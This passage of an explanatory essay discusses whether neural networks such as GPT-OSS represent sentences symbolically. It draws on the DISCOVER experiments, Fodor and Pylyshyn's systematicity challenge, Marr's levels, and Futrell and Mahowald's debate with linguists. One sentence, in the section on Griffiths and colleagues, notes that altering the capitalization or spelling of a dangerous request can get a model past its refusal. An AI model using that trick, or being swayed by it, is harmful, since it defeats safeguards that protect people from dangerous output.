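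These edits also changed the vectors of later tokens, because those vectors contain information about the earlier words. When the team edited only the vector at the word itself, replacing one word with another usually still worked, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mainly in the vector at that word, and to spread information about structure over many vectors.

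Another test bears on Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection about "John as lover". The researchers refitted the formula without examples of certain pairs, such as the letter C in third place. If a network had an unrelated vector for each pair, the other examples would reveal nothing about the missing ones. The formula could then do no better than putting the leftover letters into the empty places at random, which is right one time in six for three letters. It usually did far better, except on one type of small transformer that interleaved letters and on GPT-OSS doing arithmetic. So in most of these networks, the vector for "C in third place" shares parts with the vectors for other pairs.

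The researchers withheld the pairs only from the formula, so the result does not show that the networks would handle new combinations. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. They suggest that training may produce systematic vectors only for combinations that appear in the training data.

DISCOVER has other limits. Researchers have to propose the roles, and a scheme richer than the network's own can still fit. The method describes the finished vectors but does not explain how the network makes them. A short conventional program could do all of these tasks perfectly, so the results may not extend to looser uses of language.

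### What imperfect accuracy means

Eliminativists hold that symbols give at best a rough and often misleading summary of a network. They now have to explain why replacing the vectors for a whole problem with a symbolic formula hardly affects the score.

McCoy and colleagues also reject implementationalism, because a true symbol system would respond correctly to every edit, while GPT-OSS does so for about nine in ten. They find more direct support for limitivism in the vectors at the full stop. The separate network perfectly reconstructed 71% of the more varied sentences from GPT-OSS's middle-layer vectors and 96% from the formula's vectors, even though it had trained only on GPT-OSS's. They infer that GPT-OSS's vectors have the same symbolic structure as the formula's, but with imperfections.

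An implementationalist can reply that the voltages in a computer chip are never exactly the values that stand for 0 and 1 either. Cleaning up a weak signal makes it easier to read, but the chip was already running its program. Some edits may also have failed because the researchers' formula was slightly wrong, rather than because of a fault in the network's symbols.

The two views differ on whether the imperfections matter. A chip restores its voltages at every step, so small errors never reach the answer. If a network's deviations from the formula are similarly harmless, it is reasonable to call the network an implementation. But a purely symbolic description leaves out part of how the network works if the deviations help it judge which meaning is more likely. McCoy and colleagues think there are good reasons to expect that they do help, but have not tested it. A researcher could test this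 by replacing the vectors in tasks that depend on likelihood or shades of meaning and checking whether the model gets worse.

### Symbols for the problem, networks for the procedure

McCoy also worked on an earlier proposal to settle the dispute by giving each side its own level. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) uses symbols to answer Marr's question of what problem a system solves, and neural networks to answer how the system solves it.

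Some researchers argue that neural networks now have abilities that once seemed to require symbols. About 67% of the sentences GPT-2 wrote had a grammatical structure that matched no sentence in its training data. People also depart from symbolic rules in ways that networks reproduce. But networks learn their abilities from text and computer code, which symbolic systems such as grammars help to generate, so symbols remain the natural way to describe what the networks have to learn.

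Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that language models still differ from people. Changing the capitalization or spelling of a dangerous request can make a model answer it when it would otherwise refuse. Models also learn from trillions of words, while a person needs perhaps 10 to 100 million.

Fodor and Pylyshyn would not accept this division, because their theory was about the mind's representations and the processes that act on them. Limiting symbols to the description of the problem would concede both to their opponents. The DISCOVER results also make the division hard to maintain. For Marr, explaining a procedure includes saying how the system represents its inputs, so if a network represents a sentence as words bound to roles, symbols are part of that explanation too. Griffiths and colleagues allow for this possibility, since they expect the truth about networks to lie somewhere between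 implementing symbols and eliminating them.

### Behaving systematically and explaining systematicity

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) argue that much recent work answers the wrong question. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked why minds are always systematic, and they never denied that a network could behave systematically.

Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind could store them as a list and still behave perfectly systematically. With so few sentences, a list may even be the most efficient method. But if every mind that spoke this language had exactly these four sentences, the list would not explain why none ever had only three. To explain that, we have to say that each sentence consists of two terms and a relation, and that any term can go in either place.

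Goodale and Mascarenhas mainly criticise a small transformer that Lake and Marco Baroni presented in 2023 as an answer to the challenge. The model learns miniature languages from a few examples in its input. Some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations, such as repeating a colour three times. They gave it 100 new phrases in the type of language Lake and Baroni had used, and tried each phrase with every assignment of words to colours. The model got 51 phrases right under every assignment, 24 under only some and 25 under none.

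Irrelevant details affected the results. On one phrase, the model was right 62% of the time when the colour it had to use in a new way was green, and 16% when it was yellow. It was trained only on rules that produce between two and eight discs, and from examples it could learn to repeat a colour three times, but not nine times or even once.

These failures are evidence against one small model but provide little evidence about GPT-OSS. The argument about explanation is more general, and the DISCOVER experiments answer part of it. If a network's vector for "cats chase dogs" consists of words bound to roles, the same parts are available for "dogs chase cats". McCoy and colleagues leave it to future work to explain why training produces such vectors. Li and Webb's experiments suggest one answer, since their networks learned to separate roles from words when the training data were varied enough.

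Goodale and Mascarenhas could object that this makes systematicity depend on the data, whereas a symbol system has it by default. But they admit that it is only a default. One can write a symbolic grammar in which "a" can come first but never second, although its rules would be more complicated. The symbolic explanation therefore assumes that minds have the simpler rules. A theory of training that showed why networks end up with the simpler solution would explain systematicity in a similar way.

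### What language models can show linguists

The same questions about levels divided linguists in 2026. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald had argued that language models can teach us about human language, and a large group of researchers published replies. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) responds to them.

They first reject the idea that a system trained on strings of words can represent only statistics about strings. They point out that people learn language from sounds, and nobody concludes that people can represent only patterns of sound.

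Philip Resnik doubts that language models are useful as models of human cognition at any of Marr's three levels. According to Futrell and Mahowald, he thinks a transformer's physical form is too unlike a brain to be informative. Similar behaviour may show that people and models solve the same problem, but that would still have to be connected to a biologically plausible procedure. He sees little reason to expect similar procedures, because language breaks down into very different subproblems. He imagines aliens who learn to write by reading everything humans have ever written, and asks why their brains should work like ours.

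Resnik also mentions that sharks find prey by sensing electric fields, while dolphins use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald reply that if dolphins were scientists, they would learn a great deal from sharks whose brains they could examine freely. They would find out which parts of their own method are necessary for catching prey, and whether some more abstract description fits both animals. Futrell and Mahowald also think the parts of language processing are less separate than Resnik supposes, and cite evidence that different networks often arrive at similar representations. But this defence allows models and people to use different procedures, so a language model can suggest how people process sentences without being evidence that they do it that way.

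In a reply to the original article, McCoy suggested that language models may succeed because they have learned the formal structures that linguists describe. Futrell and Mahowald would count this as a striking victory for formal theories of language if it were shown, but they consider it unproven. They think the models' success already supports the rival tradition, which holds that people learn language from patterns of use.

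In their own view, grammatical structures are real patterns in Dennett's sense. They compare these structures to beliefs. You believe the moon is not made of cheese even if you have never thought about it, and there may be no particular thing in your head that is this belief. Attributing the belief to you still helps predict what you will say. A rule of grammar could be real in the same way without matching any one circuit.

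The philosopher Raphaël Millière, who is sympathetic to this view, expects that experiments on models' internals will show in detail which procedures the models use. Futrell and Mahowald expect less tidy answers. They argue that anyone who requires a circuit that implements a rule exactly will not find one in a large network or in a brain.
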